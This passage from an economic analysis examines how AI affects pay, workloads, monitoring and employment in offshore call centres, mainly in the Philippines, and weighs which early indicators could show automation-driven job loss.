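Many agents earn less than that midpoint. In a February 2026 BIEN survey, 20% of workers had basic pay of 15,000 to 17,000 pesos, according to BusinessWorld (2026). BIEN was campaigning for higher wages, and its respondents may not be typical, but the figures are plausible because they are close to the legal minimum. Brigada News' *BPO workers' group files petition for wage increase* reports that Metro Manila's minimum wage was 695 pesos a day when BIEN filed its petition, or about 15,100 pesos a month for a five-day week. Employers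 there have little room to cut starting pay, so if AI makes support skills less scarce, the main effect should be smaller pay rises for experienced staff.

General wages have meanwhile risen. Full-time employees earned an average of 18,423 pesos in 2022, 11.7% more than in 2020, according to the Philippine Statistics Authority's *Highlights of the 2022 Occupational Wages Survey (OWS)* (2023). The 2024 average was 21,544 pesos, but that round added firms with 10 to 19 workers. If Cabalona is right about starting pay, call-centre jobs have lost much of their pay advantage over other work.

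The statistics authority also runs an annual business survey, which the Asian Productivity Organization's *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (2025) describes as the closest official measure of the industry. The table gives total compensation per employee, which includes employers' social contributions and separation pay.

| Year | Average annual compensation (pesos) |
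|---|---|
| 2015 | 417,981 |
| 2017 | 406,000 |
| 2019 (preliminary) | 556,460 |
| 2020 | 508,229 |
| 2021 | 440,411 |

The first figure is from the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2015 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* and may cover a slightly different set of companies. The next two are from the 2019 edition, and the last two are from the 2021 edition, which the authority published in November 2023. The averages include programmers and managers. Even in 2021 the survey counted only about 849,000 workers, while the industry counted 1.44 million, so the average could change a lot if different companies answered.

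The results are also slow to arrive. The Manila Times (2025) reported the survey's 2022 employment figures in January 2025. The central bank once tracked contact-centre pay separately, but CEIC's *Philippines Information Technology Business Process Outsourcing Survey* lists that series as discontinued, with data only up to 2013. So no trustworthy public series appears to track Philippine support agents' pay from before ChatGPT to the present. In India, the large IT companies report headcount and profit margins each quarter, but not what support agents earn.

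Pay websites are current but unreliable. Payscale's *Average Entry-Level Call Center Representative with Customer Service Skills Hourly Pay* (2026) gives an average of 80.63 pesos an hour for beginners, which is below Metro Manila's minimum of about 87 pesos. Its page for mid-career agents gives 88.66 pesos, but also puts the lowest-paid tenth at 5 pesos an hour or less, which can't be right for a full-time job. The experience premium of just 10% that these figures imply is therefore doubtful.

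A proposed law would raise starting pay by setting a national entry wage of at least 36,000 pesos a month, according to SunStar's *Bill pushes P36K entry wage, hazard rules for BPO staff*. Under the earlier cost assumptions, and if the vendor's other costs stayed the same, the cost of a ten-minute contact would rise from $1.20 to about $1.65. An AI agent that fails on 15% of contacts would then save money at any price below $1.35 an attempt, up from 98 cents. The lowest price that Jabarian and Henkel give for an AI phone interview of similar length is $1.30, so a raise of this size could make software cheaper than the worker, though a smaller one would be less likely to.

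### Revenue per worker and pay per worker

CXAP, the contact-centre association, says revenue per full-time employee rose from $20,000 to $21,000 in 2026 and expects it to rise a further 5 to 10%, according to Context.ph's *AI boosts BPO productivity, talent shortage bites* (2026).

Much of that 5% increase seems to come from rounding. The Daily Tribune gives CXAP's totals as $33.9 billion in revenue and 1.68 million workers for 2025, with $35.7 billion and 1.73 million forecast for 2026. On those figures, revenue per worker rises 2.3%, from about $20,180 to about $20,640. Context.ph's own growth figures, 7% for revenue and 3 to 5% for the workforce, imply a rise of about 2 to 4%.

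Even a real increase in revenue per worker would be weak evidence about workers' pay. A full-time agent at the midpoint of the PSG range earns about $4,300 a year, roughly a fifth of revenue per worker. If the whole extra $460 went to that agent, pay would rise by more than 10%. But the money could equally go to software, rent or profit, or come from a shift towards accounting and healthcare work that different people do.

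Workers can't assume that higher revenue per worker will raise their pay. According to the official survey for 2021, revenue per worker rose by 3.6% that year, while compensation per employee fell by 13.3%. Total compensation fell by 14.7 billion pesos, although the companies employed 10.8% more people. The surplus of revenue over expenses grew by 27.8 billion pesos, and costs other than pay grew by about 96 billion. The pandemic and changes in the survey's coverage may explain part of this. Generative AI almost certainly doesn't, since ChatGPT didn't exist yet.

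### Targets and automated monitoring

An employer can also take the gain from AI by asking for more work at the same pay. Renzo Bahala, a trainee at Concentrix in the Philippines, told Rest of World in 2024 that he answered at most 30 calls in an eight-hour shift at his previous job. At Concentrix he reached that number before lunch. He had moved partly for a small pay rise, but if his afternoons were as busy as his mornings, his pay per call fell by almost half. Some of the difference may be because calls at Concentrix were simpler.

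Bahala had an AI assistant, which he found helpful, and a separate program that scored every call. It rated his tone, pitch, use of positive words, hold times and how quickly he solved the problem. He lost points for each stutter or departure from the script. He learned to steer customers towards answers that score well, such as "perfect" and "great". His base pay was fixed, but he said he could lose his incentives or his job if he repeatedly scored low. "I just see it as my boss," he said. Concentrix didn't respond to Rest of World.

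His previous employer had people check a random sample of calls, so he could make an occasional mistake or spend longer with a caller who needed it. Scoring every call may be fairer to a good agent who has one bad call, because the result no longer depends on which calls are sampled. But it also removes the slack that made the job bearable, and it rewards whatever the software can measure. An agent can score well by coaxing a customer into saying "great" without solving the customer's problem.

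Other workers describe rising targets too. An Accenture employee who checked AI output for Meta told Rest of World that managers had cut her time per item from 200 seconds to 170, so she had to check 18% more items an hour. In *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026), BIEN vice-president John Kyle Enero says that training leads to higher productivity targets, not higher salaries. He also objects to AI quality checks that give only a pass or a fail and can affect incentives.

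These accounts come from a handful of workers and an association that campaigns for them, so they can't show how common the practice is. But they fit what managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that companies commonly raise bonus targets when too many agents reach them.

How harsh the monitoring is depends on more than the software. *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) reports on interviews with 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece, who worried about new technology but traced their problems mainly to company culture, business models and relationships with managers. At the European asset manager, call analysis went to trainers, who used it for coaching. Some union contracts restrict managers from using performance data to discipline staff, according to the DeGroote School of Business in Canada. Offshore agents without a union have to rely on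 their employer or the client to show restraint.

### Relief from tedium, and harder calls

Workers also describe benefits. Paul Catacutan Aquino, who answers emails and chats in Davao City, told Guanzon that AI helps him write replies, summarise information and find possible solutions. "Anything that can make our work easier and more efficient is a big help," he said. The Concentrix workers said their AI assistant quickly retrieved a customer's earlier problems, so they didn't have to ask an irritated caller to repeat everything. At the American software company, customers became politer and asked for a manager less often after agents started receiving AI-suggested replies.

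When AI takes the easy contacts, human agents have to deal with more angry customers. Suppose an agent handles 600 contacts a month, 30 of them with angry customers. Software then settles half of all contacts but none of those with angry customers, and the remaining contacts take 40% longer on average. The agent now handles about 430 contacts a month, 43 of them with angry customers. Unpleasant conversations increase by over 40%, with fewer easy ones in between to provide some rest. A handle-time target set before the change would also be much harder to meet.

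Accent-altering software affects both the strain of the work and its pay. It shifts an agent's accent towards one the customer finds familiar, keeps the words and much of the voice, and works fast enough for conversation. Products like those from Concentrix and Sanas may spare agents some hostility from callers, though some agents will reasonably dislike software meant to hide how they speak.

In Autor and Thompson's terms, an accent familiar to callers is an expert part of phone work, because it takes years to acquire and employers select for it. Software that supplies the accent lets more people qualify, including people in countries where fewer workers sound American. Agents still have to understand the caller and find the right words, so fluency keeps its value longer than accent does.

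### Smaller rewards for experience, higher barriers to better jobs

The premium for experience within first-line support is probably shrinking. In several experiments, suggested replies narrowed the gap in output between beginners and veterans, which gives employers less reason to pay for length of service. Some of the jobs above first-line work are disappearing too, including quality assurance, a natural promotion for a good agent who doesn't want to manage people. Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry* cites BIEN's account that companies replaced quality-assurance staff with software that evaluates every call, and that hundreds were reassigned, suspended or let go. This evidence covers output and job openings, however, and no reliable pay data confirm that veterans now earn less relative to beginners.

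The pay gap between first-line support and specialist work was already wide before language models. In the official survey for 2021, companies doing finance and accounting paid an average of 890,740 pesos a year, twice the average for the whole industry. CXAP's members named AI and automation as the skills most in demand in 2025, though this doesn't show whether employers pay extra for them. The members also named a lack of ready talent as the main obstacle to using more AI.

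CXAP also counts about 100,000 unfilled positions and attributes them to a lack of skills. But the industry has to replace about half a million people a year, so 100,000 vacancies represent only about ten weeks of ordinary recruitment. A general shortage should also have pushed starting pay well above the legal minimum, and that doesn't seem to have happened. More likely, employers have plenty of applicants for first-line jobs but too few for specialist ones, or they offer specialists less than they will accept.

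Entry requirements are therefore falling for some jobs and rising for others. Workers need less skill for routine chat when AI assists them, and less for routine calls when they also have accent software. They need more skill where an AI agent has taken over the simple contacts, and for the accounting, healthcare and AI-supervision jobs that the industry hopes will replace routine support work. Workers trying to move from the first kind of job to the second have fewer easy cases to learn on and need training that employers have been slow to provide. CXAP itself complains about the slow start of Enterprise-Based Education and Training, a joint programme of IBPAP and the state training agency meant to prepare workers for jobs using AI.

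## Which early indicators to trust

The figures offshore countries publish now would show a large fall in demand for support workers only after it had happened. Trade associations usually count jobs once a year, and pay responds slowly to falling demand. Other measures change earlier, but many also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

### A test for a transformative impact

AI has transformed offshore support if total support employment across the offshore countries falls for at least three years in a row while customer contacts, including those that software settles, keep rising. Weak demand can't explain the lost jobs if contacts are rising. Using the total for all the countries avoids counting jobs as lost when they have only moved, say from Jamaica to Colombia, and three years is long enough to outlast the effects of a hurricane or the loss of one large client. Support jobs in the client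 countries must also not rise to match, because an American law that brought calls home could cause the same decline without any automation.

Suppose contacts grow by 5% a year, and the contacts left for staff take 3% longer to handle each year because software resolves the easy ones. The number of workers needed, calculated with the headcount identity used earlier, would grow by about 8% a year if the share of contacts resolved by software stayed the same. If that share started at 30%, it would have to reach about 45% after three years just to keep employment from growing.

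Nobody seems to publish total contacts, so nobody can run the full test today. The employment condition is not met anyway, because the Philippines and South Africa both added jobs in 2025. The test also leaves out jobs that were never created, so an industry whose growth only slowed would not count as transformed.

Because the test takes three years, governments and workers need faster indicators. A good early indicator changes well before total employment does and responds to AI more than to trade policy, relocation or weak demand. The data also has to be available, and companies shouldn't be able to make it look better by choosing what to disclose.

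### Young American workers in exposed jobs

The best-known candidate comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using scores for how much a language model could help with each job's tasks.

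Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the most exposed fifth. The largest is chief executives, which suggests that ADP's matching of job titles to occupations is rough. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and the researchers filled in missing titles from the same worker's other records where they could.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
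|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

The headline figure of 19% comes from the last two rows. Young workers' employment is at 0.89 of its starting level in exposed jobs and 1.10 in other jobs. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives about 0.81, so their employment in exposed jobs is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name customer support and software development among the occupations where early-career employment has fallen substantially.

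By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13% and then 16%, came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they don't form a trend with the 19% figure.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Departures fell in both groups, by at least as much in the exposed one. Base pay hardly diverged, so pay is a poor early indicator even where good data exist.

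The type of AI use also matters. Anthropic classifies conversations with its language model, Claude, by whether the user hands over a task (automation) or works on it with the model (collaboration). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation, while collaboration had no significant effect. In Anthropic's later data, customer service is among the occupations with the most automation.

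### The dispute over cause

The researchers call these patterns descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. The ILO review discusses the earlier 16% figure and cites two objections. The decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it coincided with rising interest rates, which could have hurt the same occupations.

The August update answers the interest-rate objection fairly well. Occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, or 17.8 after adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked.

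The early start of the decline is harder to dismiss. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise. The other 17 brought relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, so a return to normal can't explain them, but another long-running change could.

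Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result most. It cuts the 18-point gap to 9, which is only marginally significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, it cuts a 19-point gap to a statistically insignificant 6. This adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are good at the written knowledge that formal education teaches. But the pandemic also disrupted these young people's education. In occupations with few graduates, exposed workers up to the age of 30 fell behind, which is probably more relevant to call centres than the result for graduate jobs.

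The payroll sample may also overstate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services but disagree mainly about education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau revised its population weights. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the update, also reports that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they are calculated.

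AI probably explains some of the gap, but the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate of how much. The finding that the change came through hiring is more secure, because several other studies found something similar. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people take longer to find new jobs, while the rate at which they leave jobs hasn't risen faster than in other occupations. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that job finding and job switching both fell more among highly exposed workers.

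### Evidence that little has changed

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear relationship between AI usage and changes in US employment or unemployment in its June 2026 assessment, according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab reached the same conclusion on 14 October, and also found that changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival. According to a Brookings article, the lab's first report, from 2025, reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in highly exposed jobs should fall and more of the unemployed should come from those jobs, but found that neither had happened.

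The Yale and Stanford results can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If employment among those exposed workers had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment in the sample would be only about 1% higher. A difference that small could easily be missed in a study of the whole workforce, and the Stanford researchers themselves find no widespread displacement.

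Other American results conflict more directly. SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed, whereas Kaymak finds a larger rise in exposed occupations. The choice of exposure score may explain part of this difference, since a Brookings review of the research notes that the many scores in use don't entirely agree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

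Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) find in *Aggregate or Structural?* that the chance of finding a job has fallen most for exposed workers with a strong attachment to the labour market, but that less-exposed workers account for about half of the total decline since mid-2023. Part of young people's difficulty in getting hired therefore comes from a general slowdown. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes two studies with opposite results. Johnston and Makridis associate exposure with rising employment across whole sectors, while Tucker finds less early-career hiring in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though part of that decline may have started earlier.

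The ILO's strongest evidence against displacement comes from Denmark, where administrative records cover the entire labour market. Adopting AI had practically no effect on Danish earnings, hours or job creation up to 2024. The ILO also cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

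In a Korean survey that the ILO reviews, workers who used AI saved 3.8% of their working time but didn't produce more on average. They spent some of the saved time on leisure at work. Support agents have less chance to do that, because routing software sends them the next customer as soon as they are free. Call centres also hire many more beginners than most employers do. For both reasons, economy-wide averages are only mildly reassuring for call centres.

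### What American data reveal about offshore jobs

The ADP records don't cover workers in Manila or Nairobi. When an American company hires fewer support agents at home, it may have automated the work or sent it abroad. The American figures look the same in both cases, even though automation is a warning sign for Philippine workers and relocation means more jobs for them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether outsourcing could explain their results. Young workers also fell behind in exposed occupations that are hard to do from home, and so hard to move abroad, such as bank teller and receptionist. This is good evidence that offshoring isn't the whole explanation across the economy, but much weaker evidence about customer support, which companies have been moving abroad for decades.

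American data could still give offshore countries some warning. An AI agent saves far more money when it replaces an American worker than an offshore one, so companies have a reason to automate at home first. If entry-level support hiring falls in the United States and rises in the Philippines, relocation is the more likely cause. Automation is more likely if hiring falls in both countries while customer contacts rise. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the American figures for this comparison every month, but no offshore country seems to publish its own.

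### Comparing the indicators

The table gives a rough judgement of each indicator. Lead time means how long it would move before total offshore employment falls.

| Indicator | Lead time | Separates AI from other causes | Public data for offshore work | Resists selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Years, but gives no date | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI usage data | Months to years | Partly | Little | Partly |
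| Automated resolution share | Months | Yes, with repeat contacts | A few companies | No |
| Entry-level adverts | Months | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| New hires, by experience | Months | Partly | Almost none | Yes, from payroll records |
| Contract renewals | Months | Partly | Almost none | No |
| Vendor revenue | One or two quarters | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Vendor share prices | Long, with false alarms | No | Yes | Yes |
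| Total headcount | None | No | Yes, usually yearly | Partly |
| Suspensions | Up to six months | No | None | No |
| Service exports | Little or none | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Office vacancy | None, usually late | No | Large cities | Partly |

Exposure scores are useful for deciding which jobs to watch. ILO and World Bank researchers have scored jobs in 135 countries and warn that disruption in developing economies may arrive before the productivity gains. But support work was already highly exposed while the Philippine industry was adding 80,000 jobs in 2025, so a high score doesn't predict when employment will fall.

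Usage data are closer to what companies do, especially when they separate automation from assistance. Anthropic's newer releases include use through its programming interface, which companies can use to build AI agents. But the releases cover only Anthropic's models, so a client that switches to another supplier disappears from the data. The results of adoption surveys depend heavily on the question asked. The ILO cites US Census figures showing that about 12% of large businesses used AI for production in late 2025, far below the 70% in the executives' survey.

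The automated resolution share measures the mechanism most directly, because it is a term in the headcount identity. It is also the easiest figure to inflate, for example by leaving out phone calls, as Commonwealth Bank did. A better version would report the share of people contacting the company, by any channel, who don't reach a person within seven days, along with survey results on whether their problems were solved.

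Job adverts are easy to collect, and they can work well where each one represents a single job. On online freelance platforms, demand for writing, translation and similar skills that AI can replace fell by 20 to 50%, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. But a call-centre vendor can leave one advert up all year and hire hundreds of people from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling.

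The number of new hires is a much better early indicator than total headcount. A vendor with 10,000 workers and 30% annual turnover has to hire about 250 people a month to stay the same size. If it stops recruiting, hiring falls from 250 to zero in the first month, while headcount falls by only 2.5%. But fewer hires don't always mean fewer jobs. If turnover dropped to 26%, the vendor would need 13% fewer recruits to keep the same number of staff, so hiring figures are only reliable alongside figures for departures. Separate figures for beginners and for simple chat work would make automation easier to recognise.

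Contract renewals could give an even earlier signal, because clients decide how much work to buy before vendors adjust their staff. The terms might also reveal whether the client expects to automate the work or move it. But vendors keep contracts confidential and prefer to announce the ones they win. Vendors' revenue is public and audited, but it can fall while offshore jobs increase, as the accounts of Teleperformance and Concentrix show. Share prices react within minutes to investors' fears, so they are only a reason to look at other data.

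Suspensions of workers can reveal a lost contract months before the dismissals. In the Philippines, however, employers decide when to put workers on suspension, known as "floating status", and there seems to be no public count of these workers. A sudden rise in their number would show that clients had withdrawn work, but not whether software had taken it over.

Headcount, exports and office vacancy confirm a change better than they predict it. Headcount is essential to the test, but vendors can remove support agents and add accountants without changing the total. Exports can grow while hiring weakens, as Ammachchi describes in the Philippines now. Vacancy also depends on leases, home working and new office construction.

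Companies' explanations for layoffs deserve particular caution. In *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, Rogelberg (2026) discusses "AI-washing", where employers cite AI to justify cuts that may have other causes. Outsourcing vendors, by contrast, have an incentive to play down AI's role.

The number of new hires, broken down by experience level, is the best single indicator, provided it is reported alongside departures and customer contacts. Hiring responds quickly, and payroll records make selective reporting difficult.

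### The same revenue per worker in decline and growth

The Philippine industry's targets for 2028 show how revenue per worker, a popular measure, can fail as an early indicator. The table gives revenue per worker for 2025 and for the slow and best cases that Cruz reports.

| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker | Change in jobs since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40.0 billion | 1.90 million | $21,050 | |
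| 2028, slow case | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 | −50,000 |
| 2028, best case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 | +240,000 |

Revenue per worker differs by less than 1% between the two cases, and rounding could account for most of that, but the number of jobs differs by 290,000. A rise of 11 or 12% in revenue per worker between 2025 and 2028 would therefore not show whether the industry had shrunk or grown.

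A ratio of two totals hides any change that affects both in the same proportion. Revenue per worker is almost the same with slow growth and 1.85 million workers as with fast growth and 2.14 million, because revenue is also about 17% higher in the fast-growth case.

Customer contacts per worker would be more informative, as long as the count includes contacts that software resolves. But this ratio can also rise in a growing industry if contacts increase faster than jobs, so total contacts and total jobs always have to appear beside it.

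### Patterns across several indicators

Several measures together can often separate AI from the other causes, but no single measure can. In the table, contacts include those resolved by software, and export figures exclude the effect of exchange rates.

| Customer contacts | New offshore hires | Service exports | Further sign | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Steady | Hiring falls first for simple chat work | Vendors automate and keep their revenue |
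| Up | Down | Down | Support hiring in client countries also falls | Clients automate with their own software |
| Up | Down | Down | Hiring rises in a rival offshore country | Relocation |
| Up | Down | Down | Only work for American clients shrinks, and US support hiring rises | American trade policy |
| Down | Down | Down | Clients' own sales fall | Weak demand |
| Steady | Steady | Down | Hours worked stay the same | Price cuts |
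| Steady | Down | Steady | Departures fall by as much as hires | Lower turnover |
| Up | Up | Up | Support hiring in client countries falls | Offshoring outweighs any automation |

Real changes will often mix these patterns. For example, steady exports with fewer hires could also come from a move into better-paid services, so export figures need to be broken down by type of work. If either automation pattern lasts and total employment starts to fall, the industry is on course to meet the test.

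The most useful new data would be monthly counts of hires and departures at vendors and captive centres. The counts should separate beginners from experienced staff, chat from phone work, and support from other services, and give the client's country. Governments should also collect hours worked and the number of workers suspended and why. This needn't be a large burden. In Jamaica, where 15 to 20 companies once employed about three-quarters of the industry's workforce, a short monthly form from each would cover most of the industry.

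*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), produced in partnership with the state's employment department, uses unemployment insurance claims to follow job losses related to AI. Claims cover people who lose a job but not applicants who never get one, so an offshore government that copied only this method could overlook the reduced hiring that matters most in the American payroll data. Social security contributions would be a better source where employers report them monthly, because they can record when each worker starts and stops.

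Total customer contacts are harder to obtain because foreign clients hold the figures. A vendor in Cebu sees the calls that reach its staff, but often not those the client's software resolves first. Regulators in the client countries could require large banks and phone companies to report all contacts, the share resolved by software, repeat contacts within seven days, and the country where staff handle the rest. Offshore governments can't compel those companies to report, but they could ask for the figures in trade talks and publish only national totals, so that no client has to reveal its contracts.
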